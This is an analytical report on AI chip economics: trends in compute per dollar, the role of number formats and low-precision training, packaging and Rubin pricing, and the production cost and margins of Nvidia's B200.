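### Why the end points give 40% and the trend gives 49%

The first and last quarters alone imply slower growth of 40% a year, or a doubling in about two years. They are 11 quarters (2.75 years) apart, and (2.32 ÷ 0.92)^(1/2.75) is 1.40.

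Epoch AI's method fits a straight line to the logarithms of all twelve quarterly averages. The line rises from 0.71 to 2.13, a factor of three, while the actual average rose by a factor of 2.5. The first average is 29% above the line and the last is only 9% above it, so comparing just these two understates the line's slope.

The first quarter was also unusual because buyers spent only $3.8 billion, and nearly a third of it went to chips in the "other" group, which offered better value than Nvidia's. One quarter later, the average had fallen to 0.87. Calculating the annual rate from that quarter and the last one gives 48%, almost the same as the fitted rate.

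The Median Group, a small research group, calculated in 2018 that speed per dollar doubled every 1.5 years, but this estimate also depended on how the group fitted the trend. One of its members explained in an online discussion of the work, *How rapidly are GPUs improving in price performance*, that the group had given higher values more weight because the data did not follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

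A larger problem for the 49% figure is that the three years contain only one complete change of chip generation. If the series had ended in mid-2024, prices would have appeared to have stalled. The 90% interval comes from resampling the same twelve quarters, so it can't show how typical the switch to Blackwell was.

A longer comparison, over nine years, gives some support to the faster rate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the TPP. It therefore provides about 37 times as much TPP per dollar, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years.

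### The number format matters most

In Bergal's data, the estimate depends strongly on the number format. At street prices, speed per dollar doubled every 5.1 years for 32-bit arithmetic and every 3.0 years for 16-bit. For 16-bit operations on tensor cores, circuits that do only the multiply-and-add steps of matrix arithmetic, it doubled about every 1.4 years. These three estimates span a wider range than the main results of all the studies combined. Bergal warned that the 16-bit gains might be a one-time catch-up as designers gave more of each chip to 16-bit work. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu objected that the tensor-core trend was based on only nine data points.

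The 32-bit studies missed much of what AI developers gained because they left out tensor cores. *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that accelerators were on average about eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the H100 was 15 times as fast. An eightfold gain would have taken about seven years at the pace of 32-bit progress.

Measuring by 32-bit speed can even make the newest chips look like worse value than older ones when they are better value. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300, has a peak 32-bit speed of 80 trillion FLOP/s, against 67 trillion for the H200. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 costs around $43,000, so its 32-bit speed per dollar is over a quarter lower than that of an H200 at $26,000. However, the GB300's TPP per dollar is more than twice the H200's.

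TPP also has a weakness, because it rates a chip by whichever number format gives the highest result. According to Nvidia's datasheets, the GB300 is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic but the same speed in 8-bit. Its higher TPP therefore comes entirely from 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for inference. Rating the GB300 by its 8-bit speed, with the other chips' ratings unchanged, lowers its performance per dollar from 2.33 to 1.55, below the GB200's. The average for the last quarter of 2025 then falls from 2.32 to 1.91, the same as in the previous quarter, and the fitted growth rate falls from 49% to about 40% a year.

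In the nine-year comparison with the P100, the doubling time also lengthens, from 1.7 years to about two. For a developer that trains in 16 or 8 bits, 40% a year is therefore a safer estimate than 49%. It also agrees with the 2.1-year doubling time that Epoch AI found in 2023, although that study used 32-bit speeds and the agreement may be partly luck.

### The best chip and the average purchase

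The best value on the market can improve more slowly than the average. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu looked only at the cards with the highest speed per dollar in each month, their estimate of the doubling time rose from 2.46 to 2.95 years. Bergal found that the lowest launch price per unit of 32-bit speed did not fall between 2017 and early 2020.

The same thing happened in the newer series. The TPU v6e had the highest performance per dollar from its first sales in the third quarter of 2024. Its rating rose only from 5.68 to 5.88 by the end of 2025, entirely because of inflation, while the average more than doubled. An average can keep rising for some time without any new chip, as buyers move to better existing ones.

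The average better measures how much compute the whole industry gets for its money. A single company needs figures for the chips it can buy, and until recently customers outside Google could rent TPUs but not buy them.

### Which price, and for how much of the machine?

Nvidia's large customers negotiate their prices privately, so even careful price series depend on estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data cites press reports of $25,000 to $40,000 for an H100 in early 2024 and $20,000 to $23,000 later that year. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each, though both of his numbers were probably rounded.

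The 2023 price is the least certain and considerably affects the trend. Epoch AI uses $30,000, but also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about $24,000 in May 2023. Using the lower price raises the average for the last quarter of 2023 from 0.89 to 1.08 and reduces growth over the next two years from 61% to 47% a year. Epoch AI found no other report of sales at $24,000 during the 2023 shortage, so its higher figure is more plausible.

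Errors in the number of chips sold matter less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals for these numbers that mostly run from about two-thirds to 1.5 times the central estimate, but an error affects the average only if it changes the mix of chips, for example by counting too many GB300s and too few H100s. Overestimating the sales of every chip by the same proportion would have no effect.

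A buyer also needs servers, and including them can shrink the improvement. SemiAnalysis' estimates, cited in *Methodology*, put a complete H100 server at about $24,000 per chip for the largest buyers by 2025. That is less than the $26,000 that Epoch AI uses for the chip alone, which shows how rough these prices are. A rack of 72 GB200s cost the same buyers about $44,000 per chip. Since a GB200 has about 2.5 times the TPP of an H100, the rack provided about 35% more performance per dollar than the H100 server, compared with 76% for the chips alone. However, the rack includes much more networking equipment, some of which a buyer of H100 servers would have to pay for separately.

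### Peak speed and achieved speed

All these studies use the peak speeds that manufacturers publish. If every chip achieved the same share of its peak, such as 40%, the growth rate would stay the same because the share would cancel out. It changes only if newer chips achieve a different share. For example, if the H100 reached 40% of its peak and the GB300 only 30%, the GB300's advantage in performance per dollar would shrink from 2.33 times to 1.75 times.

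Newer chips may have lower utilisation in training because their memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than their arithmetic speed. *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that accelerators' memory bandwidth doubled every four years, while their speed doubled every 2.3 years.

In inference, on-paper comparisons can instead understate the improvement. On paper, the GB200 is only 1.76 times better value than the H100. But in tests listed in SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, Nvidia's closely related B200 delivered 4.0 to 8.2 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 when serving the language model MiniMax-M2.5. The advantage was smallest when each user received 22 tokens per second and largest at 110. Part of the gain came from lower precision, because the B200 ran in 4 bits and the H100 in 8. In a similar test against the H200, SemiAnalysis attributed the B200's advantage to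 its faster and larger memory as well as its 4-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a similar difference across the whole industry. In November 2026 the institute estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while peak 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times. The larger figure comes from a new index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Therefore, 49% a year may be too low for the cost of running models, though it is probably too high for training.

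### What 2026 has added so far

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives a growth rate of 49% a year. The data series used for that rate ends in 2025 because the sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete.

The switch to Blackwell can't raise the average much further. If all the money spent on Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2025 had gone to GB300s, the average would have been 2.47 instead of 2.32, only 6% higher. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from Rubin, its next generation, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Growth in the first half of 2026 may well have been closer to the flat period of 2023 than to the doubling of 2025.

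A growing share of TPUs could offset this. *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. At the prices Google pays, a larger share of TPUs would raise the average considerably. But Google and Broadcom have also begun to sell TPUs to other companies, and Epoch AI plans to use the average price that all TPU customers pay, which could by itself shrink the TPU's apparent advantage.

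The series uses only purchase prices, so it will not show the increase in rents in 2026. It might not show a higher sale price for an existing chip either, because Epoch AI keeps only one price for each chip except the H100 and H200.

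## What made chips deliver more per dollar, and can it continue?

Between 2016 and 2025, computing performance per dollar in Nvidia data-centre chips rose about 37-fold, but transistors per dollar rose only about 2.5-fold. Most of the improvement came from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor, through circuits built for matrix multiplication and through shorter number formats. Even shorter formats would add little, so future progress depends more on cheaper transistors and larger packages.

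### From the P100 to the GB300

Nvidia's P100 cost $5,699 at its launch in 2016, according to the hardware database TechPowerUp. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and has roughly 200 times the TPP.

The P100 performed 18.7 trillion 16-bit operations per second, by Nvidia's 2016 datasheet. The GB300 performs 15,000 trillion in 4 bits. That is 800 times as many, but TPP counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, which leaves 200. The published specifications are detailed enough to split this figure into four factors:

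| Source of the gain | P100 | GB300 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 610 mm² | up to 1,716 mm² | 2.8 |
| Transistors per mm² | 25 million | 121 million | 4.8 |
| 16-bit operations per second per transistor | 1,200 | 12,000 | 9.8 |
| Extra speed in 4-bit arithmetic | none | 1.5 times | 1.5 |
| All four together | | | about 200 |

The P100 was a single die, while the GB300 joins two, each about the size of the reticle limit, 858 mm², which is the largest area a chip-making machine can print in one exposure. If the GB300's dies are slightly smaller than that, the area factor is a little smaller and the density factor a little larger. The two factors must multiply to 13.6, because the transistor count rose from 15.3 billion to 208 billion, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator* and Nvidia's description of Blackwell Ultra.

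The largest factor, 9.8, comes mainly from tensor cores. The P100 had none and ran 16-bit arithmetic by packing two operations into a circuit designed for one 32-bit operation. Nvidia has also reduced the chip area for work that AI does not need. The GB300 performs about 1.4 trillion 64-bit operations per second, less than a third of the P100's 4.7 trillion. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is only 8.6 times as fast as the P100, a smaller increase than the one in transistors. Its 32-bit speed per dollar is 1.6 times that of the P100, after nine years.

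The last factor is 1.5 because the GB300 is six times as fast in 4 bits as in 16, while the shorter numbers alone would make it four times as fast. Nvidia gained the extra speed partly by reducing 8-bit integer performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*.

Adding silicon does little to improve performance per dollar, because buyers pay for the extra silicon. Transistor counts rose 13.6-fold while prices rose 5.5-fold, so a dollar bought 2.5 times as many transistors, an improvement of about 11% a year. The remaining 15-fold gain came from the last two factors. These are sale prices, which include Nvidia's profit and 18 times as much memory, so the production cost per transistor may have fallen by a different amount.

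Measuring from the P100 also makes the gains look larger, because it was Nvidia's last large data-centre chip without tensor cores. At launch it cost $305 per trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of $92 for the V100 of 2017 and about $18 for the B200 of 2024. The price fell by 70% in the year that tensor cores were introduced, then by about 21% a year for seven years.

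Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed grew by 36% a year, excluding the extra gains from tensor cores. At that rate, speed would increase 16-fold over nine years, close to the increase in transistors.

### What shorter number formats added

Zheng and colleagues fitted two long-run trends in the price of compute to Epoch AI's hardware data to estimate when regenerating an AI image would become cheaper than storing it. The price of computing speed falls by about 30% a year when every chip is rated by its 16-bit speed, and by about 41% when each is rated by its speed in the shortest number format its tensor cores support.

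These are gains of 43% and 69% a year in speed per dollar. The shorter formats therefore added 19% a year on top of the 16-bit trend, or about a third of the total progress on a logarithmic scale. But this extra gain came in steps, when Nvidia added 8-bit arithmetic to the H100's generation and 4-bit to Blackwell. A developer benefits from each step only if its models still train well with less precise numbers.

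### What low precision costs in accuracy

Eight-bit training already works in large models. The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which kept selected parts of the calculation at higher precision. In the Tsinghua experiment, 8-bit training had a penalty equivalent to losing 2% of the compute.

Four bits are harder because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. In Nvidia's format, NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which stretches those values to fit the block. This raises storage to about 4.5 bits per number. Developers also use stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with odds that make the average correct. A Hadamard transform mixes neighbouring numbers so that one very large value does not push the others towards zero.

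Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues at Nvidia and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria ran the largest of the recent experiments, reported in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026). They trained two models on a trillion tokens each, keeping the last 15% of the layers in 16 bits. The final loss was almost 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and about 0.8% higher for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. When they put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, its training broke down after 300 billion tokens.

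The gaps were similar in smaller experiments. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that a correction for unusually large values reduced the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. However, that run used only 60 billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that some of the weaker methods looked better at first.

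A 1% increase in loss from 4-bit training can waste a lot of compute, because most of a large model's loss is irreducible. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the best model trained with that much compute has a loss of about 2.06 nats, of which 0.25 is reducible. If 4-bit training raises the total loss by 1%, a 16-bit run could match it with 64% of the operations. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the reducible loss is only 0.063 nats, so with the same 1% increase, a 16-bit run could match the 4-bit run with 23% of the operations.

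So 4-bit operations would have to be at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth using in the small run, and 4.3 times as fast in the large one. The GB300 is rated as six times as fast in 4 bits as in 16. But if 15% of the work stays in 16 bits, the whole run speeds up by at most 1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 6), or 3.4 times, which is enough for the small run but not for the large one. The result is sensitive to the size of the gap, and at 0.8% the large run would break even.

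Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments. They trained a 430-million-parameter model in various combinations of formats. Using 4 bits only in the backward pass raised the loss by as little as 0.32%, while using them only in the forward pass raised it by at least 0.94%. The best recipe with 4 bits in both passes raised it by 1.07%. They also fitted a scaling law in which some rounding error remains however large the model or dataset. Under this law, the best precision rises with the compute budget, so the largest runs should use the fewest 4-bit operations.

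Other researchers disagree about whether the error is permanent. *Quartet* (2025) treats rounding as a loss of effective parameters and training tokens, which a developer can make up for with a larger model or more text. It therefore suggests that 4-bit training might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a mathematical analysis, also argues that low precision need not impose a minimum error. But *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that, at low precision, adding training data eventually makes a model worse.

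Kim and colleagues' law predicted the results of held-out runs with up to 11 times less squared error than its rivals. But their largest model had 0.9 billion parameters, so no one can be sure that the law holds for a model a thousand times larger. The breakdown that Agrusa and colleagues saw is a good reason for caution, because a developer who relied on short tests would have missed it.

Even if 4-bit training worked perfectly, there would be little more to gain from shorter numbers. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would reach 1 bit, which can represent only two values and can't be halved again.

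### Smaller transistors and larger packages

A denser manufacturing process makes each transistor cheaper only if the price of a given area of finished silicon rises by a smaller percentage than the density. TSMC plans to introduce its A14 process in 2028 with 20% more transistors per unit of area than the earlier N2, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. If the same area of silicon also costs 20% more, each transistor costs the same as before. A13, due a year later, adds only 6%, which leaves less room for a price rise.

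The same article puts the usual gain from a full new process at 15–20% every three years, or 5–6% a year. Between the P100 and the GB300, density grew by about 19% a year.

Since transistors are shrinking more slowly, TSMC is putting more silicon into each package. It mass-produces packages whose base layer is 5.5 times the reticle limit, and it plans to reach 9.5 times that limit in 2027, 14 times in 2028 and more than 14 times in 2029. The largest would hold 24 compute dies, stacked on top of one another, and 24 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside an accelerator's processor.

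TSMC expects such a package to have 48 times as many compute transistors as a 2024 package with two dies on its older N7 process. Only a factor of four comes from density, and the remaining factor of twelve comes from using 24 dies instead of two. Nvidia's 2024 chips already used a denser process than N7, so its own gain would be smaller. Heat could reduce the gain further, because a die at the bottom of a stack is hard to cool and designers often use it for memory instead of arithmetic. That would halve TSMC's figure to 24 times.

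Tom's Hardware expects these packages to cost about ten times as much as high-end ones from the mid-2020s. With 24 to 48 times as many transistors, they would provide 2.4 to 4.8 times as many per dollar, a gain of 19–37% a year over five years. This range is rough because the cost is a journalist's estimate and the starting point is an old process.

A large package also speeds up communication between dies. The two dies of a GB300 exchange 10 terabytes of data per second, but the link between separate GB300s carries only 1.8. Faster links raise utilisation, which lowers the cost per FLOP even if the price per transistor stays the same. But larger packages also use more power. The P100 drew up to 250 watts and the GB300 draws up to 1,400, and a package of 14 reticles would probably need new cooling methods.

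### Rubin's value for money

Rubin, Blackwell's successor, is the first test of whether progress continues. It has 336 billion transistors, 62% more than the GB300. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that TSMC makes Rubin on a 3nm process. Like the GB300, Rubin has two compute dies, so most of the increase must come from higher transistor density.

Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin, but according to a footnote in its specifications, this assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the figure is 35,000 trillion. The GB300 specifications also list 8-bit and 16-bit speeds with sparsity, so those have to be halved before the two chips can be compared.

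Nvidia does not publish a price. The best available estimate is from the bank Morgan Stanley, which puts Rubin at $55,000 per chip for the largest buyers (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*). The bank estimates that the 72 chips in a GB300 rack cost about $2.5 million, or $35,000 each (Wccftech, *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*). Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at around $43,000, but using Morgan Stanley's prices for both chips makes the comparison fairer. For complete racks, Morgan Stanley estimates $7.8 million for Rubin and about $4 million for the GB300.

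| | GB300 | Rubin | Speed | Speed per dollar, chip only | Speed per dollar, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 15,000 | 35,000 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 8-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 5,000 | 17,500 | 3.5 times | 2.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 2,500 | 4,000 | 1.6 times | 1.0 times | 0.8 times |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

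Rubin offers much more compute per dollar than the GB300 to developers who train in 8 bits, but no more to those who train in 16. Its 16-bit speed and price both rose in line with its transistor count. Rubin costs $164 per billion transistors and the GB300 costs $168, so the new manufacturing process has saved buyers almost nothing per transistor. Nearly all of the gain comes from giving more of the chip to 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

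The gain per dollar is smaller for a whole rack because other components have also become more expensive. Memory accounts for about $2 million of the $7.8 million, more than five times as much as in a GB300 rack.

Other price estimates would change the result considerably. The investment bank Bernstein puts a Rubin rack at $9.1 million, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. If a GB300 rack costs $4 million, the gain per dollar would be only 3% at 4-bit precision and 54% at 8-bit. A source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* gave $5–7 million for a Rubin rack but $6–6.5 million for a GB300 rack. If the two cost about the same, buyers would get the full gains of 2.3 times at 4-bit and 3.5 times at 8-bit. The article warns that many quoted prices come from manufacturers and exclude a proper warranty,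 so quotes from different sellers may not cover the same thing.

### How long can the gains last?

The first reason to expect continued progress is Rubin's 8-bit speed, since large models already train in 8 bits. On the TPP scale that rates an H100 at 1 and a GB300 at 2.33, Rubin would score about 4.2 at a price of $55,000. This score does not depend on 4-bit training, because Rubin reaches the same TPP in 8 bits as in 4. The average dollar spent on chips will therefore buy considerably more compute as customers switch to Rubin, as it did when they switched to Blackwell.

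Nvidia expects even larger gains for complete systems. It projects that Rubin can train a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in a month with a quarter as many chips as the GB200, the first version of Blackwell. Rubin's 4-bit speed is 3.5 times the GB200's, so most of the projected saving comes from higher peak speed and little from better utilisation. Nvidia also projects that some kinds of inference will cost a tenth as much per token. Both figures are the seller's forecasts, and independent tests would be better evidence.

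Progress may slow because the largest gains came from changes that designers cannot repeat, such as adding tensor cores and moving from 16 bits to 4. Rubin continues this approach by giving even more of its silicon to short formats, but the chip's area limits how far that can go. After that, designers will need more transistors per dollar, which denser manufacturing now improves by only a few per cent a year.

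Earlier forecasts of a slowdown have been partly right. In 2020, Bergal suggested that the gains in 16-bit arithmetic might be a one-time catch-up. The V100 had already brought the largest of those gains, and the price of 16-bit speed has since fallen much more slowly than in the year the V100 came out. But 8-bit and 4-bit formats then brought new gains, so developers who could use them saw much less of a slowdown.

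In *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu forecast that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at a 32-bit speed of 100 to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s. They assumed that transistors cannot shrink beyond roughly the size of a silicon atom. Rubin has a 32-bit speed of 130 trillion FLOP/s, up from about 80 trillion for the GB300. This is near the bottom of the predicted range, and progress shows no sign of stopping, but the predicted period has not begun. The forecast covered only 32-bit arithmetic, so even if it had been exactly right, it would have missed most of the progress that mattered to AI developers.

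Over the next year or two, 8-bit performance per dollar will likely rise further with Rubin, unless higher memory prices cancel the gain. Beyond that, the 21% a year fall in the price of 16-bit operations after the V100 is probably a better guide than the 49% figure, because it excludes both the arrival of tensor cores and the move to shorter numbers. If prices fall 21% a year, the price of an operation halves in about three years.

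## What does an accelerator cost to make, and why does it sell for more?

Nvidia pays about $6,400 for the parts and assembly of a B200, a Blackwell chip that sells for $30,000 to $40,000. The two dies that do the arithmetic account for only about $900 of that cost, and the memory costs three times as much as the dies. Nvidia's profit is several times larger than the total production cost. Cheaper silicon would therefore barely lower the price of the same chip, but denser silicon still helps buyers because each chip performs more operations.

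### The parts of a B200

The figure of $6,400 comes from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Nvidia does not disclose what each part costs, so the estimate relies on analysts' figures, company accounts and press reports.

| Component | Basis of the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 192 gigabytes at about $15 each | $2,900 |
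| Packaging | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue | $1,100 |
| Losses from failed packages | Dies and memory that nobody can recover | $1,000 |
| Two logic dies | $17,000 wafer, 60% of dies usable | $900 |
| Everything else | Circuit board, power delivery, assembly, tests | $500 |
| Total | | $6,400 |

The cost of the dies follows from the price of a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across, which Epoch AI puts at $17,000. Each of the B200's two dies has an area of about 800 mm². Dividing the area of the disc by 800 gives 88 dies, but rectangles do not fill a circle, and the outermost 3 millimetres are unusable. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is:

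**Dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)**

Here d is the usable diameter, 294 millimetres, and S is the area of a die. The formula gives about 62 dies, or $274 each. Some will not work, because a single defect can ruin a die and a large die is more likely to contain one. At a yield of 60%, TSMC gets 37 good dies from the wafer. Each good die then costs $457, and the pair costs $914. Epoch AI considers yields from 40% to 70%, at which the pair would cost from about $1,370 down to $780.

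Packaging is harder to price because neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes the price of a package. TSMC joins the dies and the memory with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and the B200 uses a version, CoWoS-L, that connects them through tiny silicon bridges. Epoch AI starts from TSMC's total revenue from advanced packaging and assumes that 70–85% of it comes from CoWoS. It then estimates how much of that Nvidia paid and divides by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips.

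Epoch AI also has to estimate Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS revenue. It starts from Nvidia's reported share of CoWoS wafer capacity, 63–70%. Nvidia's packages are large and complicated, so its wafers probably cost more than average, and Epoch AI therefore multiplies that share by between 1.0 and 1.3.

### Why a failed package wastes its memory

TSMC has to attach the memory during packaging, before anyone can test the finished package. If the package fails the test, its dies and its memory are lost, even if every one of them worked beforehand. The average loss for each good package is:

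**Loss = (cost of dies + cost of memory) × (1 ÷ packaging yield − 1)**

At a packaging yield of 80%, TSMC has to start five packages to get four good ones. One set of dies and memory costs about $3,800, so the lost set adds $950 to the cost of each good package. About three-quarters of that loss is memory. Counting those losses, Nvidia buys about $3,600 of memory for every B200 it can sell, which is more than half of the production cost.

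Epoch AI does not apply the same correction to the other two items. The packaging estimate divides TSMC's revenue by good packages only, so it already includes the cost of failures. Workers mount the circuit board and power hardware after the package passes its test, so these parts aren't wasted on packages that fail it.

The packaging yield is the least certain number in the estimate. Epoch AI considers yields from 65% to 95% and puts the resulting loss at $420 to $1,700, which corresponds to yields of about 90% and 69%. Blackwell's packaging yields were low at first, but according to the methodology of Epoch AI's data on chip components, a change to a mask (a stencil used to print the circuits) solved the main problem by late 2024, and yields kept improving in 2025. If memory prices had stayed the same, a recently made B200 might therefore have cost somewhat less than $6,400.

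### How far to trust the estimate

Production cost is a small part of the B200's price, even allowing for the uncertainty in the estimate. If the lowest die yield, the lowest packaging yield and the highest memory price in Epoch AI's ranges all applied at once, the B200 would cost about $8,700 to make, less than a third of a $30,000 sale price. With the highest yields and the lowest memory price, it would cost about $5,300.

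An outside estimate gives a similar result. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James estimated that a B200 costs about $6,000 to make and an H100 about $3,100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*. Epoch AI estimates $3,480 for the H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of the H100's 80. These H100 and H200 estimates are both well below the $5,300 that Cottier and colleagues derived for the H100. If the analyst is right, the production cost of 10¹⁸ FLOP on an H100 is about $0.06 instead of $0.11.

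The $6,400 covers one chip on its module, but not research, software, servers, networking or data centres. It includes the profits of Nvidia's suppliers, because it counts wafers and memory at the prices TSMC and memory makers charge.

Memory prices are now the main reason to doubt the total. Epoch AI assumed $14 to $17 per gigabyte, but suppliers negotiate each contract privately, and Nvidia has since reported steep increases in its memory costs. At a packaging yield of 80%, each extra dollar per gigabyte adds $240 to the cost of a B200. If the price doubled from $15 to $30, the chip would cost $3,600 more to make, for a total of about $10,000.

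### Memory's growing share

Memory's share of the cost was already rising before 2026. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated cost of each component by the number of chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon produced each quarter. The memory figures include stacks lost in failed packages, which is one reason they exceed the 45% for the B200 in the table.

| Component | Share, Q1 2024 | Share, Q4 2025 | Spending, 2024 | Spending, 2025 |
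|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | | | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, the four companies' quarterly spending on packaging more than quadrupled, while their spending on memory rose more than sixfold.

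The main cause was the amount of memory on each chip. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, the B200 has 192 and the B300, the chip in the GB300, has 288. Going from the B200 to the B300 adds 96 gigabytes of memory, which cost $1,440 at $15 per gigabyte, but no logic dies, since both chips have two. By the end of 2025 the B300 made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales, according to the component data, and Nvidia accounted for 77% of the four companies' spending.

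Memory's share probably did rise, although each percentage is uncertain. If only the cost of memory is in doubt, its share was 48–56% at the start and 60–67% at the end, and these ranges do not overlap. If memory is at one extreme of its plausible cost and all the other components are at the opposite extreme, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%, which overlap slightly.

### From $6,400 to $35,000

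Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the sale price of $30,000 to $40,000 in a 2024 television interview. He later said that the price would vary because Nvidia would mostly sell complete systems. At $35,000, the middle of his range, the sale price exceeds the production cost by $28,600. The gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what was sold, is 82%.

Research costs account for only a small part of the gap. Huang put Nvidia's spending on its modern GPU designs at more than $10 billion. $10 billion spread over 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips is between $2,000 and $2,200 per chip, and each additional chip sold lowers the average.

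Nvidia's accounts support a figure of about that size. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion. It spent $9.2 billion, or 8% of revenue, on operating expenses, which cover research, software development, sales and administration. The same share of a $35,000 chip's price is $2,800. Operating profit, what remained after these expenses and the direct costs, was 67% of revenue.

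Most of the gap is therefore profit, which depends on how much buyers are willing to pay. A cloud company compares the price of a chip with what the chip can earn, and hardly considers what it cost to make. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, four years of constant use would bring in $82,000 from an H100 that sold for $26,000. The owner has to pay for servers, electricity and a building out of that, and cannot be sure that rents will hold.

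Software makes it harder to switch from Nvidia to another chipmaker, because developers have written much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it takes time. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia's chips run every model and that an owner can reassign them between customers or tasks. This is a sales argument, but that flexibility matters to an owner who does not know what customers will want in three years.

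Scarcity also keeps the price up. In 2023, when packaging was in short supply, Nvidia's partners sold H100s for $30,000 to $40,000. In August 2026 Kress expected revenue to grow by about 70% in the next fiscal year and said that customers' forecasts implied faster growth than Nvidia could supply. A company that sells everything it can make has little reason to lower its price. But a temporary shortage cannot be the whole explanation. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price fell by only 13% from 2023 to 2025, even though TSMC greatly expanded packaging and Nvidia released a better chip in that time.

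Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks, together with processors, cables and switches. Kress said that Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data-centre power rose from roughly $18 billion with the H100 generation to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin. Part of that increase pays for equipment other than the accelerator. The price of the chip alone depends partly on how one divides the bill, so the company-wide margin is firmer evidence than the 82% margin for a single chip.

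### Why Nvidia expects a lower margin

Nvidia's company-wide gross margin in the quarter to October 2026 was 74.8%. Epoch AI attributes the difference between this and the chip-level margin mainly to the other parts of servers and racks, which probably have lower margins. The 74.8% also covers graphics cards for games and other products.

Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71–72% in the following quarter. A fall from 74.8% to 71.5%, the midpoint of that range, would mean that direct costs rise from 25.2 to 28.5 cents per dollar of sales, an increase of 13%. Kress had given the reason in August, citing "extreme pricing conditions in memory". She said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in the next year.

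Higher costs reduce Nvidia's margin because it had already agreed prices with its customers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Nvidia is absorbing the cost increase on those orders. New prices take effect in fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027, and Nvidia expects the margin to recover to 72–73%. It has not said how large the price increases will be or which products they will affect.

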